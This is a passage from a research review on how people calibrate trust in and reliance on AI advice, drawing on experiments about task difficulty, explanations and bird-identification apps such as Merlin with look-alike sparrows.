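Users form their opinion of an app over a long series of answers. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured how trust changes over such a series in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. In each of 40 trials, their 75 participants had to recognise a picture they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid. They then rated their trust in the aid, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the participant's own answers. Wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points, so one error cancelled out roughly two to four correct answers.

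Trust rose more when advice corrected a participant's mistake (1.9 points) than when it confirmed a correct answer (1.2 points). Wrong advice also seemed to reduce trust more when participants had been right on their own, although this difference was only marginally significant. Both results fit the idea that people judge an AI by comparing it with themselves.

Yang and colleagues told participants after each trial whether their final answer was right. Birders usually have to check for themselves, which is much easier with robins than with sparrows. In the invented example, one misnamed robin lowers the odds that the app is good from 1:1 to 1:10 (a probability of 9%). Each correctly named robin then multiplies the odds by 99/90, or 1.1, so it takes about 24 of them to return to even odds. Three correctly named sparrows would be enough for an expert, because each multiplies the odds by 70/30,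 or about 2.3. A beginner can't tell whether the sparrows are named correctly, so has to rely on the robins.

By contrast, even a user who notices an error on a sparrow may excuse it because sparrows are hard. The excuse is reasonable each time, but the user learns little from the error. If the app is wrong about half of all Savannah Sparrows, the user may take a long time to discover this. Meanwhile, one misnamed robin, perhaps in an odd pose against an unusual background, can make the user trust the app less on sparrows than its accuracy warrants.

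The simple ability model makes this worse because it represents the app's ability as a single number. A user who thinks this way can't conclude that an app is good at identifying sparrows but poor at robins, or good at Song Sparrows but poor at Savannah Sparrows. Kelly and colleagues found that people can form separate opinions of an AI's abilities in different subjects, but expect those abilities to be more strongly correlated than a person's.

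Feedback only partly corrected this. Most participants in the trivia experiment saw the other player's true score after every set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. People who saw a low-scoring AI lowered their expectations for all four subjects after the first round, including maths and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. By the end they had a fair idea of its average score, but their estimates for the separate subjects were still too close to that average. A birder could similarly learn that an app is right nine times in ten without learning which birds it tends to get wrong.

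### Applying these results to birds

The target-detection and railway experiments mostly concern image difficulty, which anyone looking at the picture can notice. But a clear photograph of a little brown bird may give a beginner no hint that the bird is hard to identify. In the maths experiment, participants tried each problem before predicting ChatGPT's result, so they could feel how hard it was. A beginner who confidently calls every streaky bird a Song Sparrow doesn't feel that difficulty, so they may not doubt the app.

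Projection should also do less harm with birds than it did with maths. Dreyfuss and Raux used maths problems whose difficulty for humans did not predict the AI's errors. In Suzuki-Ohno and colleagues' study of bees, a user who projected would usually have been right about where the network was weaker. They could still have overestimated how much weaker it was, or been wrong about an exception such as the native honey bee.

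People might predict those exceptions better from their experience with other apps than from how hard they find the task themselves. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that image classifiers tend to make mistakes similar to one another's and different from people's. So a birder who has seen one app misidentify robins in flight has some reason to check another app's identifications of robins in flight, even though any birder would find them easy.

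## Experiments on following advice as tasks get harder

In most experiments that record behaviour, people follow an AI more often as a task gets harder. P1, however, trusted Merlin less when a bird was hard to identify. The two results are compatible if a hard task lowers people's confidence in their own answer even more than their confidence in the AI's.

### An algorithm that is equally accurate on easy and hard images

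*Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments with psychology students. Each task had easier and harder images. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, and the researchers told participants its accuracy.

In the first experiment, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and 32 others judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The advice appeared automatically on some trials. On the easier images, students were right about 90% of the time, and the advice improved their accuracy by only 2 or 3 percentage points. On the harder images, it improved their accuracy by 13 points for mammograms and 4 for dots. Even with the advice, they were right only about 60% of the time on the harder images, but they would have been right 70% of the time if they had always followed it.

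In the second experiment, 162 students judged dots and had to press a key to see the advice, which took a second to load. They asked for it on 8% of the easier trials. On the harder ones, they asked 30% of the time if they had practised only on easy trials, and 40% if they had also practised on hard ones. Those who practised on hard trials had seen that they were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Difficulty accounted for 61% of the variation in requests that the other factors didn't explain.

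The third experiment, with 65 students, tested whether people would rely on the algorithm more if they knew the best strategy. The researchers told one group that using it only for the harder images would get 70% of them right. This group asked for advice on 56% of the harder trials and the other group on 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups followed the algorithm more on hard images than on easy ones, but much less than they should have.

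Students also asked for advice on 11% to 17% of the easier trials, where they hardly needed it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the students were testing the algorithm on images where they knew the answer. This test was informative because the algorithm was equally accurate on all the images in the experiment. A birder who tests an app the same way on a cardinal learns less, because an app that recognises cardinals may still misidentify sparrows.

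The students knew the algorithm's accuracy, so they had no reason to doubt it more on the harder images. Liang and colleagues therefore show how people respond when a task is harder for them but not for the AI. By contrast, nobody had told P1 how accurate Merlin was on little brown birds.

### Advice from an algorithm or a crowd

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments in which participants knew less about the algorithm's accuracy. About 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and estimated again. The researchers told them the advice came from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 people. The advice was the same under both labels, and in the first two experiments it was always the true number.

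When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and finally answers 150 has a weight on advice of 0.5. In the first experiment, hard photographs raised this weight by 0.08 to 0.15, depending on the analysis. The algorithm label raised it by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. This extra effect on hard photographs was almost the same in all three experiments.

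People gave more weight to any advice on hard photographs, and slightly more still if they thought it came from an algorithm. Perhaps they expected a crowd to have as much trouble with these photographs as they did, and an algorithm to have less. That would agree with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people only partly assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for an AI. But Bogert and colleagues analysed only people's confidence in their own guesses, which fell on hard photographs, not their confidence in the algorithm.

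People don't always prefer an algorithm's advice. In two experiments in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, human advice influenced people more than AI advice when the advisers were equally reliable, but not when their accuracy varied. Bogert and colleagues mention earlier studies in which task difficulty didn't affect people's preference for algorithms, or made them rely on algorithms less.

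People also turn to chatbots more often when tasks are harder. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people short tasks with an easier and a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. People chose to use a chatbot on 38% of the easier versions and 57% of the harder ones. Others, who only stated a preference, said they would use it on 20% of the easier versions and 46% of the harder ones. People can therefore understate their reliance, which is a reason for caution when comparing interviews with experiments.

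### Images that are hard for the AI too

A blurred photograph can be hard for both the user and the AI. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers created this situation in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* by distorting photographs of everyday things, such as boats and dogs, at eight levels of severity. Each of their 132 participants sorted 256 pictures into 16 categories, with an AI's help on three quarters of them. One group of participants had an AI that was less accurate than people, another had one that was about as accurate, and the third had one that was more accurate.

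All three groups did better with the AI than without it, even the group whose AI was less accurate than they were, and more accurate classifiers led to larger improvements. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues show these gains in graphs and don't give an overall effect size. They also compared each group with an ideal in which an answer counted as right if either the person or the AI was right, and found that people came close to it.

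The AI was often wrong on the pictures where participants had low confidence. Someone who copied the AI's answer whenever they felt unsure would have done worse than the participants did. But participants rated their confidence with the advice already on the screen, so a low rating may partly mean that the advice looked unconvincing.

Participants had three advantages over a beginner trying to identify a sparrow. They could already recognise boats and dogs, they learned the right answer after every picture, and they could see how confident the AI was. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think that familiarity with the objects and constant feedback helped participants judge when to follow the AI.

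### Knowing which images you will get wrong

To use an AI selectively, people need to know when their own answer is likely to be wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. Participants saw 100 photographs of animals and objects, each with ten possible answers. For each photograph, they could either answer themselves or let an AI classifier answer, without seeing what it chose. They knew the AI's overall accuracy was 77%.

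| Who classified the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone (149 participants) | 71.7% |
| People who could hand images to the AI (154) | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that handed its uncertain images to people (146) | 87.0% |

The option to delegate improved people's accuracy by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The AI was much better at choosing which images to hand over. It passed an image to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below people's average accuracy.

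On images that at least 70% of people could classify, participants delegated sensibly, with the share who delegated rising by about 5 percentage points for every 10-point drop in human accuracy. On harder images, the share who delegated was unrelated to difficulty.

In a second study, 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Average certainty followed difficulty closely on the easier images but not on the harder ones, where people were about as sure of an image that most would get wrong as of one that over half would get right. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they couldn't tell which hard images they would get wrong, not because they disliked using the AI.

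The certainty ratings still predicted accuracy. When participants in the basic version of this study answered for themselves, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest certainty and 87% at the highest. The researchers advised another group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4. This group delegated 34% of images, up from 13%, but their accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. When all images rated below 4 were delegated automatically, accuracy rose by 2.7 points, which was small but statistically significant. In a third study, people saw the correct answer after every image, but they delegated no better.

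The AI was also wrong more often on the images that people got wrong. Fügener and colleagues report that at least one of the person and the AI was right on 89.9% of images, so both were wrong on 10.1%, compared with 6.5% if their errors had been independent. From this we can calculate that the AI was wrong on about 36% of the images a person got wrong, but only 18% of those the person got right. Participants would have been justified in doubting the AI more on images they were likely to get wrong, but they should still have delegated those images, because the AI was right on about 64% of them.

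### Objective and perceived difficulty

A task's objective difficulty is how often people get it wrong or how complex it is, and its perceived difficulty is how hard it feels to the person doing it. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment by Parkes in which people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt harder, but not when it was objectively more complex.

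In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people also adopted the AI's answer more often when they were less confident in their own first answer. They adopted it 82% of the time when their initial confidence was 1 out of 5, and 36% of the time when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. The analysis was exploratory and the experiment didn't manipulate confidence, so the result doesn't prove that low confidence caused people to switch.

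Another experiment measured perceived difficulty without asking people about it. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain activity of 34 people as they identified distorted pictures. They used the recordings to sort each person's pictures into low and high mental workload. They used the judge-advisor design and chose the pictures so that the AI was right on 80% of them at every level of difficulty.

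They then calculated RAIR and RSR, adjusting RSR to allow for more than two possible answers. High workload reduced RSR: the odds of sticking with a correct first answer against wrong advice were about a tenth as large (odds ratio 0.10). For example, someone who kept 80% of such answers under low workload would keep about 29% under high workload. RAIR did not change significantly.

People were more likely to accept wrong advice on hard pictures than on easy ones, but no more likely to accept right advice when they needed it. On easy pictures, people using the AI did better than people or the AI alone. On hard pictures, they did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so they would have scored higher by always following its advice.

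Relying more on an AI for tasks that feel hard can also be a mistake if the AI is worse at them. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues mention an experiment by Chiang and Yin on cases unlike those in the AI's training data, where the AI may be less accurate than usual. People relied on the AI more for these cases because they thought they themselves were doing worse on them. P6 also worried that Merlin might be less accurate on a sick bird, but doubted the app more as a result.

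### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Whether explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong seems to depend on how difficult the task is. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues had 200 people read short biographies and choose each subject's profession from five options. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its suggestion.

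The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when answering without the AI, on a scale from 0 (everyone gave the same answer) to 1 (people seemed to be guessing). If 84% chose the same profession, the difficulty was 0.2, and if 52% did, it was 0.6. This measure counts a biography as easy if nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer, and it might count some look-alike birds as easy for the same reason.

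People agreed with the wrong suggestions much more often on hard biographies. For each 0.1 increase in difficulty, the odds of agreeing rose by a factor of about 1.5 without explanations and 1.9 with them, according to the model's estimates. Explanations reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5. Above that, people who saw explanations agreed with the wrong suggestions slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use an explanation to catch a mistake only if they have a good idea of the answer themselves.

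Participants saw the AI's suggestion before answering, so this agreement includes people who would have chosen the same wrong profession anyway, and there were more of them on hard biographies. The AI's suggestions increased wrong answers at every level of difficulty, compared with answers given without an AI. The size of this increase did not differ significantly between people who saw explanations and people who didn't, so the evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance on easy cases is weaker than it appears from agreement rates alone.

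Participants did not seem to notice any change in their reliance. Of the 91 who answered an optional survey, those recalling hard biographies reported thinking about the AI's suggestion no more than those recalling easy ones.

In Zhang and colleagues' EEG experiment, heatmaps that highlighted parts of the picture made no significant difference on easy or hard pictures. But in an earlier experiment with mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on harder tasks when they made the AI's answer easy to check. A hard maze takes more effort but has one clear solution, so people can confirm a suggested route. An explanation that points to yellow spots in a warbler's tail might work the same way if the photograph shows the tail and the user knows what the spots mean. Highlighting a sparrow's streaky breast gives a beginner much less to check.

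### Whether doubt and reliance rise together

As with the novice and the 20 little brown birds, lower confidence in an AI can go with greater reliance on it. For this to explain the experiments, people's confidence in the AI must fall on hard tasks, their confidence in themselves must fall further, and they must follow the AI more as a result. The experiments measured different parts of this:

| Experiment | Difficulty varied? | Confidence in own answer | Confidence in the AI |
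|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Yes | One overall estimate, in the first experiment | One overall estimate, in the second experiment |
| Bogert and colleagues | Yes | Measured | Not measured |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | Yes | Measured, with advice visible when given | Not measured |
| Fügener and colleagues | Yes | Measured in two of four studies | Not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues (EEG) | Yes | Measured, but not analysed | Not measured |
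| Zhang and colleagues (biographies) | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |
| Colombatto and colleagues | No | Measured | Measured |

The last row refers to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025). In its first study, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could ask for an AI's suggestions. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information. People asked for advice more when they had less confidence in themselves and more confidence in the AI. The paper also cites research suggesting that self-confidence may matter more than confidence in the AI. But the study didn't compare easy and hard events, so we can't tell which kind of confidence falls faster as a task gets harder.

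The best evidence on that question comes from Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment. As problems got harder, participants lowered their expectations of a person about twice as fast as their expectations of ChatGPT. If people judge themselves as they judged another person, they would doubt ChatGPT more on hard problems but have more reason to follow it, because their doubts about themselves would grow faster. However, the participants were predicting a stranger's answers, and they had no chance to follow ChatGPT's advice.

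Each part of the explanation therefore has some support, but none of these experiments tested all of it together, and one result fits it poorly. If people switch on hard tasks because they have lost confidence in themselves, they should accept more right advice as well as more wrong advice. In the EEG experiment, they accepted more wrong advice but not more right advice. This may be because wrong answers on easy pictures are often slips, which people recognise as soon as they see the AI's answer. They would then already accept most of the right advice on easy pictures, leaving little room for an increase on hard ones.

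The explanation also applies only to people who notice that a task is hard. Fügener and colleagues' participants often didn't notice that the hardest images were hard, and beginners may not notice that sparrows are hard to identify. An experienced birder such as P1 does notice, but may still know enough to give a better answer than the app.

The choices available to people may also explain part of the conflict with the interviews. In most of these experiments, people who doubted the AI could rely only on their own judgement. But P1 could ask another birder, and an app user can record "sparrow species". People might therefore accept fewer of an app's answers in everyday use than in an experiment, even if they feel equally unsure in both.

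Raees and Papangelis say that studies of appropriate reliance often don't consider task difficulty, although it can change people's behaviour considerably. They don't count how many of their 22 experiments omitted it, but their table of common interventions lists only two experiments under task difficulty. In both, difficulty made reliance less appropriate.

In a direct test, birders would first identify easy and hard species without the app and estimate the chance that each answer is right. They would then see the app's answer, estimate the chance that it is right, and either adopt it, keep their own or leave the species unidentified. The explanation would be wrong if they adopted more of the app's answers on hard species than on easy ones even where their confidence in the app had fallen further than their confidence in themselves.

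## Experiments with bird photographs

Several research teams have had people identify birds in CUB-200 photographs with an AI's help. Their experiments didn't compare easy species with hard ones, so they can't show whether people rely on an AI differently for the two. They do show how people use an AI's answers about birds that look alike, and which of the AI's mistakes people miss.

### Telling two sparrows apart

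In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 342 people in the UK to decide whether each of ten photographs showed a Le Conte's Sparrow or a Savannah Sparrow. Participants first saw three example photographs of each species. The researchers used only pictures that clearly showed the chest, sides and other relevant parts, so most of the difficulty came from how similar the two species look.

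The AI was a concept bottleneck model, which first looks for named features and then predicts the species from those features alone. Three of its features pointed to Le Conte's Sparrow (a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides) and three to Savannah Sparrow (a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest). Every participant saw eight photographs that the AI identified correctly and two that it got wrong.

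One group worked without the AI and another saw only its species label. A third group also saw which features the AI had detected. The fourth could switch these features on or off and see whether the label changed. This table shows how often each group was right:

| | No AI | Label only | Label and features | Label and editable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten photographs | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
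| The eight the AI got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| The two the AI got wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

We derived the three approximate figures, which are not in the paper, from the figures it reports. For the label-only group, 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × *x* = 79%, so *x* is 55%. Because the published percentages are rounded, each derived figure could be off by four or five points.

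The label alone improved accuracy by six points, which was not statistically significant. Both groups that saw features did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than the label-only group.

The label seems to have raised accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 14 points when the AI was wrong. The drop is uncertain because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons). If both effects are real and would stay the same with a different AI, the label would lower accuracy overall if that AI were right less than about 56% of the time, since 0.56 × 11 ≈ 0.44 × 14.

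Bogani and colleagues did not record people's own answers before showing them the AI's, so we can't calculate RAIR or RSR directly, but we can estimate them roughly from the group that didn't see the AI's answers. That group disagreed with the AI on 26% of the photographs it got right and about 69% of those it got wrong. If seeing the AI's answer only ever moved people towards it, then 11/26 (42%) of those who would have wrongly disagreed switched to the AI's answer, as did 14/69 (20%) of those who would have rightly disagreed. People therefore had some ability to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

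By the same estimate, showing the features raised these shares to 62% and 28%. The features made the label more persuasive in both cases, so they don't seem to have helped people catch mistakes. With editable features, the shares were 58% and 13%. That would be an improvement in judgement, but the differences between the groups on the AI's errors are too uncertain to rely on.

People working alone did almost as well on the photographs the AI got wrong as on the others, so participants could often have identified those birds correctly themselves. The pool contained only four such photographs, which makes this weak evidence about sparrows in general.

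### Checking the AI's features

Participants who could edit the features mostly did so sensibly. They changed 33% of the features that the AI had detected wrongly and only 5% of those it had detected correctly. They were right on 88% of the photographs where they changed something and 79% of those where they didn't.

However, 30 of the 86 people in this group never changed a feature. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, and its advantage over the label-only group's 79% is barely statistically significant. But people who edit features may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding participants who made no edits made no comparable difference in a second experiment, on emails. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since being careful may help more when the features are easy to see.

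The feature names were also partly misleading. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers trained the detectors on labels for a buff nape (the back of the neck) and a brown crown, but told participants that the features were a "warm-coloured eyebrow" and a "crested head". Participants who corrected the eyebrow were therefore correcting a detector trained to recognise a buff nape. A yellowish eyebrow could also mislead a beginner, because Savannah Sparrows usually have some yellow in front of the eye.

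Wrongly detected features may even have led people to reject correct labels. Participants who could see the features but not edit them seemed less likely to follow a correct label as the number of wrong features rose. This trend was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the trend among participants who could edit the features.

Participants rated their trust in the AI after the task, and overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. However, those who had edited features got more birds right with the AI than the label-only group did, yet agreed less that it could outperform a novice, with a median of 4 against 5 on a seven-point scale.

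### Comparing sparrows with emails

In the email experiment, 363 people judged whether messages were legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without the AI, 81% with its label, and 83% with its features, whether or not they could edit those features. Bogani and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help when people find the task difficult.

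This comparison is weak evidence about difficulty because people were almost equally accurate on the two tasks without help (76% and 73%). The sparrow task did feel harder to them. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their email answers but only 12% of their sparrow answers.

The tasks also differed in other ways. People in the UK read emails every day but rarely see a Le Conte's Sparrow, a North American bird. The sparrow features were also more clear-cut. When two of the researchers labelled them independently, they agreed 90% of the time for the sparrows and 74% for the emails. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

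The effects were also similar in size. The label improved accuracy by five points for emails and six points for sparrows. Only the improvement for emails was statistically significant, because the estimate for sparrows was less precise.

People who saw the features caught more of the AI's mistakes on the familiar email task, but not on the sparrows. They were right on 68% of the emails that the AI got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. For the sparrows, the figures were about 50% and 55%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion, from their experiment with biographies, that an explanation helps people catch a mistake only if they already have a good idea of the answer.

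Another problem with the sparrow experiment is that the researchers excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and about two thirds of those failures were in the group without the AI. They then assigned later participants to particular groups to even out the numbers. The results stayed the same when they analysed only the first 400 participants, whom they had assigned at random. But the people who remained in the group without the AI may have been unusually attentive, in which case the experiment would understate how much the AI helped.

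### Clear and unclear photographs

Casolin and colleagues varied difficulty within one experiment, though not the difficulty of the species. Their 274 participants, mostly psychology students and online workers, identified birds in the same 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs (58%), about as often as participants were on their own, and the researchers told participants that its accuracy was similar to an average person's.

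The researchers rated each photograph's "complexity" from 1 to 4. A clear view scored 1, and an angle that hid some of the bird's defining features scored 2. Photographs that also had some distortion scored 3, and those with severe problems, such as pixelation or deep shadow, scored 4. The score covers only the difficulty of the image, so a sharp photograph of a Savannah Sparrow would score 1 even though the species is hard to identify.

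Participants whose first answers were right at least as often as the AI's relied on it more appropriately when the photographs were complex. They accepted more of the AI's useful corrections on complex photographs than on clear ones (RAIR was between 1 and 16 percentage points higher) and kept more of their own correct answers (RSR was up to 12 points higher). Both ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

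Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for RSR in their EEG experiment, where it fell when pictures demanded more mental effort. One possible reason is that able people look more carefully when they can see that a photograph is poor. If so, the result may not apply to clear photographs of similar species.

The researchers' scoring method may also have contributed to the result. They gave a score of 50% to participants who had no cases that counted toward one of the measures, for example because they never started out wrong when the AI was right. Participants must lack such cases more often when each person's 12 photographs are divided into clear and complex ones. If the researchers used the same rule there, these filled-in scores could explain part of the difference.

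The paper is also unclear about how much the AI improved accuracy. Its results section reports larger improvements on clear photographs than on complex ones, for both stronger and weaker participants. Its discussion describes weaker participants' greater improvement as "particularly noticeable on high-complexity cases". The two statements are compatible if the second means that the gap between weaker and stronger participants' improvements was largest on complex photographs. Either way, the experiment doesn't clearly show that the AI helped most on complex photographs.

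### Similar photographs as an explanation

The study's main purpose was to compare explanations. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw highlighting on the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI, or the two photographs from its training data that it treated as most similar, or both. The similar photographs had no species names.

| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Improvement in accuracy |
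|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 89% | 7.2 points |
| Highlighting | 33% | 84% | 4.1 points |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 79% | 7.3 points |
| Both | 50% | 73% | 5.5 points |

People who saw similar photographs accepted more of the AI's correct answers than people who saw only highlighting. But they also gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the photographs improved accuracy no more than the AI's answer alone did.

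In a second task, participants had to guess the AI's answers for four new birds using only its explanations. When the AI was wrong, people who saw good-quality similar photographs guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than those who saw good-quality highlighting. They could often tell which species the AI had chosen, but in the main task this kind of explanation made people worse at rejecting its mistakes.

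### Experienced birders and beginners

Participants in these two studies had little knowledge of birds, but Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 136 people, many of them through birding and conservation groups. They used a quiz on six birds, ranging from a Downy Woodpecker to a female Hooded Warbler, to separate 83 experts, who averaged 84%, from 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

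Each participant then identified 12 birds, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The birds were all warblers, wrens, swallows, sparrows, or finches and grosbeaks. The AI had correctly identified 86% of the test pictures from these families, but the researchers chose pictures so that it was right on exactly half of the ones each participant saw.

Half of the participants saw explanations in words and the other half saw the three most similar training photographs. Subtracting the improvements that the paper reports from the final scores gives each group's accuracy without the AI:

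| | Alone | With the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, explanations in words | 6% | 46% | 50% |
| Non-experts, similar photographs | 8% | 43% | 50% |
| Experts, explanations in words | 48% | 57% | 50% |
| Experts, similar photographs | 46% | 55% | 50% |

The non-experts were in the same position as the novice with the 20 little brown birds. The AI was wrong half the time, but they could name only about one bird in 14 themselves, and they would have done slightly better than they did by accepting every answer the AI gave. The experts were about as accurate as the AI, and experts working with the AI did better than either alone.

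Even the experts often deferred to the AI when they shouldn't have, and how often they did so depended on the three similar photographs shown as an explanation. In half of the cases, all three showed the species the AI had named. In the other half, at least two showed some other species. The researchers call the matching photographs "correct" explanations, even when the AI's answer was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, experts kept their own correct answer only 29% of the time if the photographs matched the AI's answer, compared with 57% if they didn't. The non-matching photographs sometimes showed the correct species. In one case, the AI labeled a Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler but displayed three photographs of Tennessee Warblers.

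When the AI was right, non-matching photographs made non-experts less likely to rely on it. Their RAIR was 26 percentage points lower than with matching photographs. For example, the AI correctly identified a Nashville Warbler but showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart as the most similar birds. A beginner who sees three birds that look nothing like theirs could understandably reject the correct answer. Across all the birds, non-experts were right 37% of the time with non-matching photographs and 49% with matching ones.

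The accuracy of the verbal explanations mattered much less. The experts' RSR and the non-experts' RAIR differed only slightly between accurate and inaccurate explanations, and the differences were not significant. The explanations were short and vague, mentioning features such as a yellow belly, black stripes on the breast and a grey head, and Morrison and colleagues note that some could fit several species. An explanation that fits many birds gives people little reason to accept or reject a particular identification.

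*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) is a later analysis that appears to use the same participants, since the number of people and their quiz scores are identical. It adds a questionnaire on whether people prefer to think in words or pictures. Those with a stronger preference for pictures accepted more of the AI's correct answers but also gave up more of their own correct ones. They seem to have followed the AI more in general, without being better at judging when it was right. Because the data are apparently the same, this isn't independent confirmation of the earlier results.

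### Cautious wording

The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Some used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some used "might be" and "appears to be", and others were neutral. The wording had no significant effect on RAIR or RSR, for experts or non-experts.

Yet afterwards, 31 of the 136 participants said the wording should depend on how confident the AI was, and 17 said it should depend on how ambiguous the picture or the bird was. One of them wanted cautious wording for "less distinctive IDs like most sparrows", and for females, young birds and winter plumage. This is very close to P1's rule for when to doubt Merlin, but this participant wanted the app to apply it.

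Cautious wording could still be useful. Every participant saw each style of wording equally often with right and wrong answers, so "might be" carried no information about whether the AI was right, and participants lost nothing by ignoring it. If an app used cautious wording only for birds it often misidentifies, users would have a reason to notice it and might respond differently.

### Why people miss look-alike errors

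The studies suggest that an AI's mistakes are hardest to notice when it confuses similar species, because the species it names fits the bird almost as well as the right one. The beginner who checked a Savannah Sparrow against pictures of Song Sparrows had this problem.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen asked participants to accept or reject a classifier's labels for bird photographs from CUB-200. The wrong labels that participants accepted included confusions between similar terns, gulls and sparrows.

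Similar photographs can make this worse because they aren't independent evidence. In both Casolin's and Morrison's studies, the researchers found the photographs by comparing the network's internal description of the new picture with its descriptions of the training pictures. If the network's description of a Savannah Sparrow is close to its descriptions of Song Sparrows, the network will tend to name the wrong species, and the comparison will tend to retrieve Song Sparrow photographs that seem to confirm the mistake.

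We can use the invented app again to estimate how much a visual check helps. The app was right on 98% of 80 distinctive birds and 75% of 20 little brown birds. Suppose a novice compares each photograph with a reference picture of the species the app named, and rejects the answer if the birds look different. Suppose also that the novice never rejects a correct answer, and catches 90% of the errors on distinctive birds, where the wrong species usually looks different, but only 10% of the errors on brown birds.

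| | 80 distinctive birds | 20 little brown birds |
|---|---|---|
| App's errors before the check | 1.6 | 5 |
| Errors that pass the check | 0.16 | 4.5 |
| Chance that an answer is wrong before the check | 2% | 25% |
| Chance that an answer is wrong after it passes | 0.2% | 23% |

Comparing the bird with the picture removes most of the remaining doubt about a distinctive bird but almost none about a brown one. Brown birds account for about three quarters of the app's errors before this check, and for nearly all of the errors the novice still believes after it. So a user who thinks "it looks just like the picture" should be much less reassured about a sparrow than about a cardinal.

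This supports P1's doubt about little brown birds even if an app makes only slightly more errors on them, because the user will catch fewer of those errors. But it isn't a reason for the novice to prefer their own guess.

A better check would compare the bird with more than one species. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues showed people photographs of several species that the AI ranked as likely, instead of only the top one. Even a beginner can then see that the bird could belong to more than one species. With these photographs, people over-relied on the AI less and made more accurate decisions.

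### Varying species difficulty and AI accuracy separately

None of these experiments can show why people doubt an AI's answer about a hard species. They might have learned that the AI makes more mistakes on hard species, or they might assume it does because humans do. Bogani and colleagues used one pair of species and one level of AI accuracy. Casolin and colleagues varied the quality of the photographs, and Morrison and colleagues drew all their birds from families with many similar species.

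To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the AI's accuracy independently of how hard the species are for people to identify. Researchers could first test people without an AI, using only clear photographs, to find which species they usually recognise and which they often confuse. They could then pair each group of species with a more accurate and a less accurate AI, and let participants learn each AI's accuracy through practice with feedback.

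Dreyfuss and Raux's formula shows what to look for. Suppose that people misidentify 10% of the easy species and 50% of the hard ones, and that the AI is wrong on either 5% or 25%. The table shows the error rate that participants would expect from the AI at different values of λ, the degree to which they judge its difficulties by people's:

| Species and AI's actual error rate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
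|---|---|---|---|
| Easy species, 5% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Easy species, 25% | 25% | 17.5% | 10% |
| Hard species, 5% | 5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Hard species, 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |

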